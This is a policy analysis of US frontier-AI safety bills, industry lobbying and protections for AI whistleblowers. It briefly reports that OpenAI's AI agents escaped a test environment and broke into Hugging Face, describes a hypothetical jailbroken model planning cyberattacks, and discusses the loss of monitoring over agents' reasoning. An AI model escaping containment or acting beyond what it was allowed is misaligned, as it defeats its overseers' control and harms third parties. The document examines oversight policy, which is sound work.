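After SB 53 became law, legislators in other states could copy it or go further. Terms.Law (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a ratchet, in which the company endorses a bill in one state, then a stronger bill in the next. OpenAI, by contrast, wants the states to settle on a single standard. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism" because the common rule would come from the states rather than Congress.

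That account fits Illinois and Massachusetts well but New York poorly, because the New York bill became weaker over time and Anthropic was initially one of its critics.

### New York

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The June version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later violations.

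The AI Alliance, which had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, told New York lawmakers that their bill was unworkable. Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that it would hurt the United States while its adversaries raced ahead. Jack Clark of Anthropic was milder, saying on X that his company had no official position, but he complained about the bill's broad definitions and multimillion-dollar fines for what might be technical violations. He thought the fines could endanger smaller companies.

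The worry about smaller companies seems overdone, since the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Clark had a better point about the fines. The June bill set the same maximum for filing a report late as for releasing a dangerous model, which is a much more serious failure.

That December, the bill's sponsors agreed with Hochul to drop the ban on risky releases, replace the spending test with a revenue test, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%. These changes became law only in March 2026, so the companies' statements from December concern a version that was not yet in force.

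OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support while also calling for a federal law. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, told The New York Times that transparency laws in two of the largest states should inspire Congress to build on them.

OpenAI gave up little by supporting New York's rewritten act. SB 53 was about to apply to the company anyway, and the New York act was nearly a copy that mostly added a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a more powerful regulator. OpenAI's support need not mean that it had changed its mind about the June bill. Hostility to the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, continued after the rewrite, and industry election spending targeted his run for Congress.

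### Illinois: a shield from lawsuits

OpenAI and Anthropic clashed more directly in Illinois. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reported on April 17 that the two were backing opposing bills on who should be held responsible for a catastrophe caused by AI. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which contained a liability shield. Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois* says OpenAI put its lobbying budget behind the bill and cites a Wired report that Anthropic was lobbying against it.

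Normally, someone injured by a company's carelessness can sue for negligence. They have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm, but not that the company knew about the danger. The shield in SB 3444 would have protected a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead regardless.

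The shield would therefore have mattered most where a developer was careless but not reckless. Suppose a model helps someone make a biological weapon because its safeguards had a fault that any competent test would have found, and the developer never ran such a test. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families would have a case, but they might lose because the developer could argue that the attacker was the real cause. Under the shield, they would probably lose at the outset if the developer's reports were on its website.

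There is a reasonable case for shielding developers from liability for disasters. No court has decided what "reasonable care" means for a frontier model, so a developer can't know what standard a jury will apply after a disaster. Damages for a single event could exceed what the company is worth or could insure. Most of the feared catastrophes would also involve a criminal the developer never met. A company facing unlimited liability for strangers' crimes might keep a useful model off the market. If protection depends on publishing reports, the company at least has a reason to publish them.

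The last of these advantages had mostly disappeared by 2026. California's SB 53 already required the leading developers to publish such reports, so Illinois would have been giving them protection in return for something they already had to do.

The shield would also have discouraged developers from testing their models thoroughly. A developer that finds a serious danger has to fix it or risk being called reckless, and it can avoid much of that risk by not looking. Negligence law discourages this because failing to look can itself be careless.

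Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with its 2024 request that the quality of a company's safety framework count in deciding the company's liability after a catastrophe. Under the bill, liability would have depended on whether the developer had published the reports, with little regard to their quality.

A narrower shield might be defensible if it protected a developer only when an independent body had judged its safeguards adequate. That would restore the reason to look for faults. But the developer, the state and the victims would then all depend on the quality of the outside review, and none of the state laws in force at the time required an outside review of whether safeguards were adequate.

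### Illinois: the annual audit

Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which the legislature passed in May 2026 and Governor Pritzker signed in July. According to Terms.Law, Anthropic backed the bill. The clearest evidence of OpenAI's view came later. By August, it was telling Massachusetts lawmakers to copy the Illinois law.

In August 2024, OpenAI told Wiener that frontier AI safety was a matter for the federal government, but two years later it was recommending a state law that required it to hire an outside auditor every year.

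An annual compliance audit is fairly easy for a well-organized company to pass, because a developer only has to follow its framework faithfully, even if the framework is weak. The audit still has some value because it could expose a company that promised a test and skipped it, which outsiders would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

### Massachusetts: asking how dangerous the models are

Just after midnight on July 24, 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a $575.4 million borrowing package for economic development with AI rules attached, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The part that split the companies is in an amendment from a Senator Rush, printed as the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It would give large frontier developers three new duties:

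- Publish a report on the catastrophic risks of their models and renew it at least every 180 days. The report must also cover any model in internal use that is materially more capable than the ones the public can use.
- Hire a third party each year to audit compliance with the law's transparency rules, much as in Illinois.
- Hire a third party at least every 120 days to evaluate the models themselves.

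The evaluators would independently assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models can automate AI research, and say whether they disagree with anything in the developer's risk report. The developer would have to show them unredacted documents, let them use its most capable models and give reasonable answers to their questions. It could require them to work on its premises and take nothing away. A public version of their findings would follow within 30 days of delivery.

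Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). OpenAI opposed it, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Google did too.

### What would a shorter interval catch?

Developers release models several times a year, so an annual check can be badly out of date. A check every 120 days would be more current, but the Massachusetts amendment does not tie evaluations to releases, so a developer could launch a new model the day after an evaluation ends.

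An evaluator can examine a finished model before release only if an evaluation begins while the company still holds the model internally. If evaluations come at regular intervals and releases fall at random between them, the chance of this is the time between the model's completion and its release, divided by the interval between evaluations. The Illinois audit doesn't test models, so the middle column below assumes a hypothetical annual check that does.

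| Days between finishing a model and releasing it | Chance that an annual evaluation begins before release | Chance that a 120-day evaluation does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 13% |
| 30 | 8% | 25% |
| 60 | 16% | 50% |
| 120 | 33% | 100% |

If a hypothetical developer released six models a year and kept each one for 30 days before launch, annual evaluations would miss an average of 5.5 of the six before release, and evaluations every 120 days would miss 4.5. The shorter interval would triple the number evaluated before release, but most models would still reach the public without an evaluation.

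The numbers are based on random timing, but companies choose their dates. A cooperative developer could have evaluators arrive shortly before each major launch. An evasive one could have them arrive shortly after and still meet the amendment's 120-day limit.

The shorter interval is more useful for models that have already been released. A model released at a random time would have its next evaluation after 60 days on average under the Massachusetts proposal, compared with about six months under an annual requirement. The earlier evaluation could matter a good deal if evaluators found a problem the company could still fix, for instance by tightening a safeguard or withdrawing access. The evaluators would also see powerful models that the company used internally and didn't plan to release.

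The case for the Massachusetts proposal depends more on what its evaluators would assess than on how often they would do it. Even if an Illinois auditor came every week, they would only check whether the company had kept its promises. If legislators mainly want someone to examine models before the public gets them, they should tie the requirement to release, and perhaps keep a periodic check for models used internally.

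### OpenAI's objections

According to Ryan, OpenAI's most serious complaint is that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the attacks legislators fear. Taken literally, this complaint looks wrong, because the amendment does not make developers wait for an evaluation, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt AI development.

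Outside evaluations could delay model releases even if the law doesn't require companies to wait. The staff best able to answer an evaluator's questions about cyberattacks may well be the staff preparing the next cyber model, so answering could slow that work. Executives might also hesitate to release a model a week before an outside body published a report on it, since a bad report would be embarrassing and could be cited in a lawsuit. If the model helps defenders find flaws in their software, they would go without that help during the delay. Nobody knows how long these delays would be, because no state has tried such a system.

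Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be more like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison is a fair description of the burden but a weaker argument against the evaluations, because a check like the Illinois audit would show little about whether the model itself is dangerous, which is what worried the Massachusetts senators.

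The burden may be slightly worse than OpenAI has said. The amendment requires a developer to engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report and to hold an evaluation at least every 120 days. If a company publishes a report every 180 days, the longest gap allowed, the evaluations for consecutive reports begin at least 150 days apart, so the company needs another one in between. That makes about four evaluations a year. The company could reduce this to three by publishing its risk reports every 120 days, but it would then have to write more reports.

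The supply of evaluators is also a problem. The amendment requires the attorney general to publish standards for them, look into licensing them and help new organizations get started, which suggests that senators doubted whether enough good ones exist. The attorney general would have a year to produce this plan, but the evaluations could begin as early as January 1, 2027, so developers might have to hire evaluators before the state had defined who is qualified.

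Payment is also a problem. The amendment forbids evaluators to depend financially on the developer, but unless the state finds another source of money, the developer pays them at market rates. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, but it can choose a friendlier evaluator next time, and an evaluator with few other customers would know that. The amendment partly addresses this by requiring evaluators to tell the attorney general about their funding and other recent work for the developer.

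OpenAI's remaining argument is that rules should be uniform. Inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion," Fowler told Bloomberg in a report by Ryan. OpenAI made the same argument in letters to the conference committee and to Senator Barry Finegold on August 18 and 19, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* quotes the warning that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result."

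A developer could obey both the Massachusetts and Illinois rules, and perhaps use one auditor for both compliance checks. The patchwork argument gets stronger if other states add their own evaluations. If Massachusetts required an evaluation every 120 days, a second state every 90 and a third every 180, a developer that could not combine them would face about nine a year, possibly with three sets of evaluator qualifications. A clause accepting another state's evaluation as equivalent would solve most of this problem while still requiring evaluations.

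OpenAI has supported outside scrutiny under federal law. In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes a senior executive's endorsement of a federal plan for third-party reviews. A gate before deployment is stricter than anything in the Massachusetts amendment, at least for new models. OpenAI therefore seems to object partly to a fixed calendar and mostly to a single state setting the rule. A skeptic could add that a company risks less by asking Congress for a strict law that may never pass than by accepting a milder one from a legislature that is about to vote.

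According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill that would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department and override some state laws on outside evaluation. Anthropic apparently likes the Massachusetts idea but would let the federal government take it over.

### Still in committee

The Massachusetts provision had not become law by early December 2026. According to the official history in the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026), the House passed its version of the package by 148 votes to 2 on July 8. On July 30 the House rejected the Senate's version, and the two chambers appointed a six-member committee that includes Finegold to negotiate.

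The committee has until January 5, 2027 to reach a compromise and get both chambers to vote on it. NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026) reported on November 16 that the public had little idea how the talks were going and that nobody seemed in a hurry. Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27* (2026) recorded no roll calls in either chamber the following week.

Even if the negotiators keep the AI rules, Governor Maura Healey would have to accept them. She did not include them in her own economic development proposal and has been trying to attract AI companies to the state. Critics say the rules would make Massachusetts less attractive to such companies, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. ‘Future Booth’ gives residents a direct line to lawmakers*.

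A late deal would create a smaller problem, because if the chambers vote in the first days of January, the amendment's start date for audits and evaluations will already have arrived or passed. Developers might still get 180 days' grace, since the duties begin on January 1 or 180 days after a company "first qualifies" as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. But it isn't clear whether a company that already meets the test would qualify before the act takes effect. The negotiators would do well to change the date.

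### California: who may audit?

California passed two bills on AI auditors in 2026. SB 813 grew out of a 2025 proposal for the state to license private bodies that would vet AI models, and AB 1405 grew out of a proposal for a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic supported both bills in August 2026, and OpenAI announced its support the day they were signed.

Bills like these divide companies less than the Massachusetts amendment does, because companies that want more outside checks need auditors people will trust, and companies that fear bad checks also gain if the state keeps out incompetent auditors. Andreessen Horowitz complained in 2024 that SB 1047's auditors would have had no agreed standards to work from, and the industry still raises this point. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the chief executive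 of CCIA, said on December 1, 2026, that lawmakers first need to decide what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He suggested borrowing from established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Anthropic's endorsement came while the legislature was still in session and could have affected a vote. OpenAI's endorsement came too late to affect one, as did its praise for SB 53 the year before.

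### Connecticut and Utah

Frontier developers were not the main opponents in every state. Connecticut's SB 5 became a 39-section law covering chatbots, hiring software, social media and much else, and its rules for frontier developers are a small part of it. Tam's *United States* describes those rules as narrower than other states' and centered on whistleblower protections and internal channels for reporting risks. The whistleblower protections took effect on October 1, 2026.

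Opponents of the Connecticut bill often cited the needs of business, according to Connecticut Public's *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (2026). But the article mostly covers the law's effects on employers, who must now disclose how they use AI in employment decisions, so it is weak evidence that anyone opposed the frontier provisions in particular.

In Utah, the opposition came from the White House. HB 286, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, used California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and, if they ran popular chatbots that minors could reach, publish child protection plans. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on February 12, 2026, the White House Office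 of Intergovernmental Affairs told the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable.

A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, and Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The letter probably mattered a lot, since it came from a Republican administration and was addressed to the leader of a Republican majority. It does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. He said in December that Utah lawmakers were also considering mandatory audits and ways to stop companies from choosing and paying lenient auditors.

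## Where does the industry stand on protecting whistleblowers?

AI companies have fought whistleblower protections less than most other parts of frontier AI bills. Trade associations called the whistleblower clause in SB 53 redundant, and Anthropic wanted the one in SB 1047 to exclude contractors, but these were minor points in long letters. The more serious disputes have been between companies and their staff, over what people may say after they leave, whom they may talk to while they work there, and why some of them lost their jobs.

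### The gap in ordinary law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law. California's general statute works this way, and Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, call it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies. But a company can do something dangerous with an AI model without breaking any law, and these statutes may not protect staff who report it.

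They give the example of a company that tests a new model and finds that, with some jailbreaking (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), it will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could do tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Rivals are releasing their own models, so the company adds safeguards that its staff think anyone could get past, and misrepresents the test results in public. An employee tells a government agency in confidence, and the company fires them. It's doubtful whether the company broke a law, and therefore whether the employee has a case. An employee who knew this in advance might well keep quiet.

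Congress already protects some workers who report dangers, even if no law was broken. Federal employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety, and railroad workers when they report hazardous conditions. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, but New York is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Removing the whistleblower clause from New York's RAISE Act may therefore have weakened workers' protection less than the same change would have in California.

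### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreements would have barred signers from ever criticizing OpenAI, even based on public facts, so the company could hardly defend them as a way to protect trade secrets.

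Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024) reports that a company spokesperson said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, whether or not they signed. The company apologized, dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where it bound both sides.

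The assurance that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because a threat like this works best when people sign and stay quiet and the company never has to carry it out. Kokotajlo could not have known that OpenAI would give way. The promise also bound only OpenAI. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law still allowed such agreements, so any other developer could propose them.

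In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that prevented criticism about risks. They also wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert organization, and a promise not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Legislators have since acted on some of these requests, but neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill protects someone who goes to an independent organization or to the public.

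### The staff letter on SB 1047

On September 9, 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, wrote to Governor Newsom in their personal capacities and asked him to sign SB 1047. They argued that companies could reasonably test whether their most powerful models might cause severe harm, and put safeguards in place if so.

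OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so the signatories who still worked there were publicly contradicting their employers. A company's lobbying position may therefore not reflect its staff's views. The letter doesn't show what most staff thought, since its 100 signatories were a tiny share of these companies' workforces and some had already left. But signing a letter against your employer's lobbying is risky, so some people who agreed with it probably didn't sign.

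SB 1047 would have protected employees and contractors who reported dangers. In their letters, opponents wrote mostly about liability, shutdowns, perjury and whether a state should regulate AI models at all. They may have accepted the whistleblower clause, or it may have mattered less to them than a possible lawsuit over a catastrophe. Attacking the clause would also have been awkward for OpenAI, which had apologized for its exit agreements three months earlier. We can't tell from the lack of argument which explanation is right.

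There is some evidence from 2025 that parts of the industry liked the idea of protecting whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report that Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz reacted favorably to whistleblower bills like SB 53. They were writing in June 2025, well before the bill took its final form, so his reaction was not an endorsement of the law that Newsom signed. They think such bills appeal even to opponents of regulation because compliance costs so little. A company only has to refrain from retaliating, and doesn't have to publish a report, delay a release or hire an auditor.

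Besides its direct costs, whistleblower protection affects a company through what a whistleblower might reveal. Employees are the people most likely to notice that a developer has broken its own safety framework, so protecting them makes the other duties easier to enforce. A company that worried about those duties would have a reason to want fewer people protected.

### Who counts as a covered employee in SB 53

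As signed, SB 53 protects only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, a smaller group than earlier versions of the bill covered. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticized the late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

It is unclear who asked for the change. The Assembly committee's analysis attributed the bill's recent narrowing in general to opponents' concerns. The year before, Anthropic had asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047's clause, but that was an earlier bill, and the request doesn't explain why lawmakers also excluded most employees.

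SB 53's whistleblower clause doesn't cover contractors. It probably also excludes product managers, salespeople, data center technicians and engineers who train models, unless safety is part of their job. Some of these people could easily learn of a danger before the safety team does. A communications manager, for example, might be the first to notice that a draft press release doesn't match the test results.

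It will also be unclear whether the clause covers some people, such as an engineer who builds software for monitoring models but has no formal responsibility for safety incidents. That engineer might find out only by going to court after losing their job.

Still, I think "illusion" is too strong a word for what remains.

The act protects the people most likely to see a model's test results and sets a burden of proof that favors them. It also helps employees outside the safety teams indirectly, because they should be able to report violations of it under California's general whistleblower statute.

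CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet argued in a joint letter that the whistleblower clause duplicated existing law. They were largely right about reports of legal violations, but the general whistleblower statute doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

### What the federal bill would protect

Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to the bill's official record (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte introduced a House version. Obernolte had led an attempt that year to preempt state AI laws, so the bill's supporters include people who want states to regulate AI less.

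The bill protects current and former employees of AI companies, whatever their job. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) also lists independent contractors as covered, but Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor protection as an improvement in a later version of the proposal.

A worker could report a security vulnerability that might let a foreign government or someone else steal model weights or other AI technology. They could also report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They would need only a reasonable belief in what they reported, so they would still be protected if they made an honest and sensible mistake.

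The bill does not set a high threshold for catastrophic risk, as SB 53 does. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe for a danger to count as "substantial and specific." Vague fears about the future would probably still not qualify.

According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), the bill would protect workers who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Reports to journalists or watchdog groups would not be protected. Bullock and Arnold think this limit is sensible because a broader law might let a disgruntled employee hand technical secrets to a competitor.

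No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive the rights that the bill creates, and a company could not force a worker to accept private arbitration in advance. Under the bill, OpenAI's 2024 agreements could not have stopped a former employee from reporting a specific danger to Congress. But the ban on waivers covers only those rights, so a company could still pay people not to criticize it in public. The bill grew partly out of Kokotajlo's case, but it would not have guaranteed him the freedom he wanted to warn the public.

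A whistleblower who won their case could get their job back, along with double back pay and damages. According to Legal 500, they would have six years to bring a claim. For an AI researcher with millions of dollars in stock, double back pay may matter less than whether the damages include lost equity.

The bill also offers no reward for coming forward. By contrast, the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each.

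The table applies SB 53 and the federal bill to some invented cases in which a company fires someone for speaking up.

| Disclosure | SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the Justice Department that a model could help kill thousands and the company is ignoring it | Protected | Protected |
| The same tester reports a danger of $50 million in damage, with no deaths or injuries and no law broken | Not protected | Probably protected |
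| A salesperson makes the first report | Not protected by this clause | Protected |
| A security engineer tells the Justice Department that a foreign government could easily steal model weights | Only if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic or the company has violated the act | Protected |
| A safety tester tells an outside evaluator about the first danger | Not protected | Probably not protected |
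| A former employee posts a warning on X | Not protected | Not protected |

### Support for the bill, and Grassley's shortcut

When the bill was introduced, its listed supporters were the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for AI Policy, the Anti-Fraud Coalition, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, according to Capitol Releases. All six are advocacy groups. Later, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Chuck Grassley's office.

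The frontier developers' position is harder to establish. In June 2025, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial pushback from industry, though they warned that opponents might still speak up. A lack of opposition is weak evidence of support, especially this early, because a company has little reason to publicly attack a popular bill that it expects to stall.

The bill stalled for at least a year. Legisletter's summary, last updated in June 2026, lists the bill's referral to committee on the day it was introduced as the latest action. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote, because Congress treats the defense bill as one it must pass.

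In late September, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual steps if no senator objects. The attempt evidently failed, because Legal 500 described the act as still pending on November 5. It is unclear who blocked it or why. A senator might have opposed the bill, perhaps at a company's request, or might have wanted the committee to consider it first. The failure is therefore weak evidence of the industry's position.

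### What companies promise their staff

Companies can offer protection that the law doesn't require. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of seven leading developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy.

Anthropic made narrower promises in the October 2024 version of its safety framework. It said that staff could anonymously report noncompliance with the framework, and that non-disparagement agreements would not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. The second promise goes further than SB 53 and Grassley's bill, which do not protect public criticism.

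A voluntary policy has two weaknesses. The company can change it, and the company investigates itself when an employee says it broke the policy. SB 53 now requires every large frontier developer to run an anonymous reporting channel, so having one is weaker evidence of a company's attitude toward whistleblowers. How a company treats people who speak up is better evidence, though outsiders rarely see enough to judge.

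### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. According to *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), he warned that AI systems would soon be superhuman and able to hack anything, and that they might escape human control. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a cosponsor of Grassley's bill, used the resignation to argue that Congress should pass AI legislation.

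KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that an incident at OpenAI that July contributed to Coxon's decision to resign. During a test, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods) escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Coxon's warning had an unusually large effect for one employee's post. CNBC (2026) links the departure of worried researchers from Anthropic to an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In it, he called for slower development of advanced models and promised to embed outside evaluators in the company.

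Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would have covered Coxon's post. He was warning the public about where the technology was heading, while both protect reports to particular people about more specific dangers or violations. He had also resigned, so the company could not fire him for it. For someone in his position, the terms of the exit agreement matter more than a ban on retaliation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

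OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, shortly before they went public with their complaints on October 8, 2026. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the main technical contact at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR researchers examine its internal records.

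Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

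Balesni similarly said OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that they were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out under suspicious circumstances.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and allow open discussion between its staff and outside experts. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR.

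OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. Its research leaders said in an October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. They also said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company agreed with the letter's point about monitoring and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

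The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI had tolerated much criticism from these researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a recent post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. That fits the company's claim that it doesn't fire people for speaking out. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say it didn't tell them either. A company may have legal reasons to say little about individual employees, but outsiders then can't check its explanation.

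OpenAI had been in earlier disputes of this kind. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company fired two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what they had leaked. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her complaints were unrelated to the firing and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. These cases show how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI retaliates.

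The firings could discourage other staff from speaking even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups, according to CNBC. Staff who don't know what the three did wrong are safest saying as little as possible to evaluators.

### Would the bill have protected them?

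Grassley's bill was not law in October 2026, and even if it had been, it probably would not have protected Korbak and Balesni for what they told METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue that METR was acting on OpenAI's behalf during the investigation, so speaking to it was like reporting a concern internally. But METR said it took no payment for the work, and its value as an evaluator depends on its independence from OpenAI.

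The bill would have protected Korbak when he warned his superiors at OpenAI, if he reasonably believed that the company was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger. A court would have to decide whether the loss of monitoring was a specific enough danger. Korbak says OpenAI fired him over those warnings and used his contact with METR as a pretext, and that would be his best case under the bill.

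SB 53 was already in force and might support the same argument. Safety researchers who investigated a serious incident are probably covered employees, and the act lists a model evading its developer's control among the ways a catastrophic risk can arise. Korbak would still have to show that he reported a specific and substantial danger of that kind. If he also showed that his reports contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway, and would then have to produce the details it has so far kept private.

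The researchers would have a much weaker case under either text if OpenAI did fire them only for what they told METR. This is awkward because legislators and companies want outside evaluators to do more, and evaluators often depend on employees to explain a model's test results or point out what is missing from them. CNBC reports that Anthropic has acknowledged there are no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Employees therefore have to guess how much they can safely tell evaluators.

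The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same problem. It requires licensed evaluators but has no whistleblower clause to protect employees who speak to them.

Legislators could add evaluators to the list of people to whom workers may safely disclose information. The main objection is that an evaluator may also work for the developer's rivals, and the developer has good reason to control which secrets it shares. Legislators could address most of this concern by protecting only disclosures that are relevant to the evaluation and made to evaluators that the developer has engaged or the government has licensed. A company could still fire an employee for handing over unrelated trade secrets, but it could not punish one for answering an evaluator's question honestly.

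## What kind of federal law do companies want?

Most AI companies and trade groups that have stated a position want Congress to set one national standard for frontier models. They disagree about what the standard should require and how many state laws it should override. Each position is in effect an offer to accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. In 2025, several large companies backed a measure that would have given them this relief without any duties. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking Congress for outside checks that no state yet enforced.

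### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans wrote a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban had exceptions, but it would have blocked most rules written specifically for AI, and the package contained no federal safety rules to replace them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, and if the House text had become law, California and New York could not have enforced them even after passing them.

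That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt a moratorium on state AI laws. TechCrunch listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, among the moratorium's supporters. They argued that companies should not face a patchwork of different laws. That argument supports having one set of rules, but the moratorium would have left frontier developers with none.

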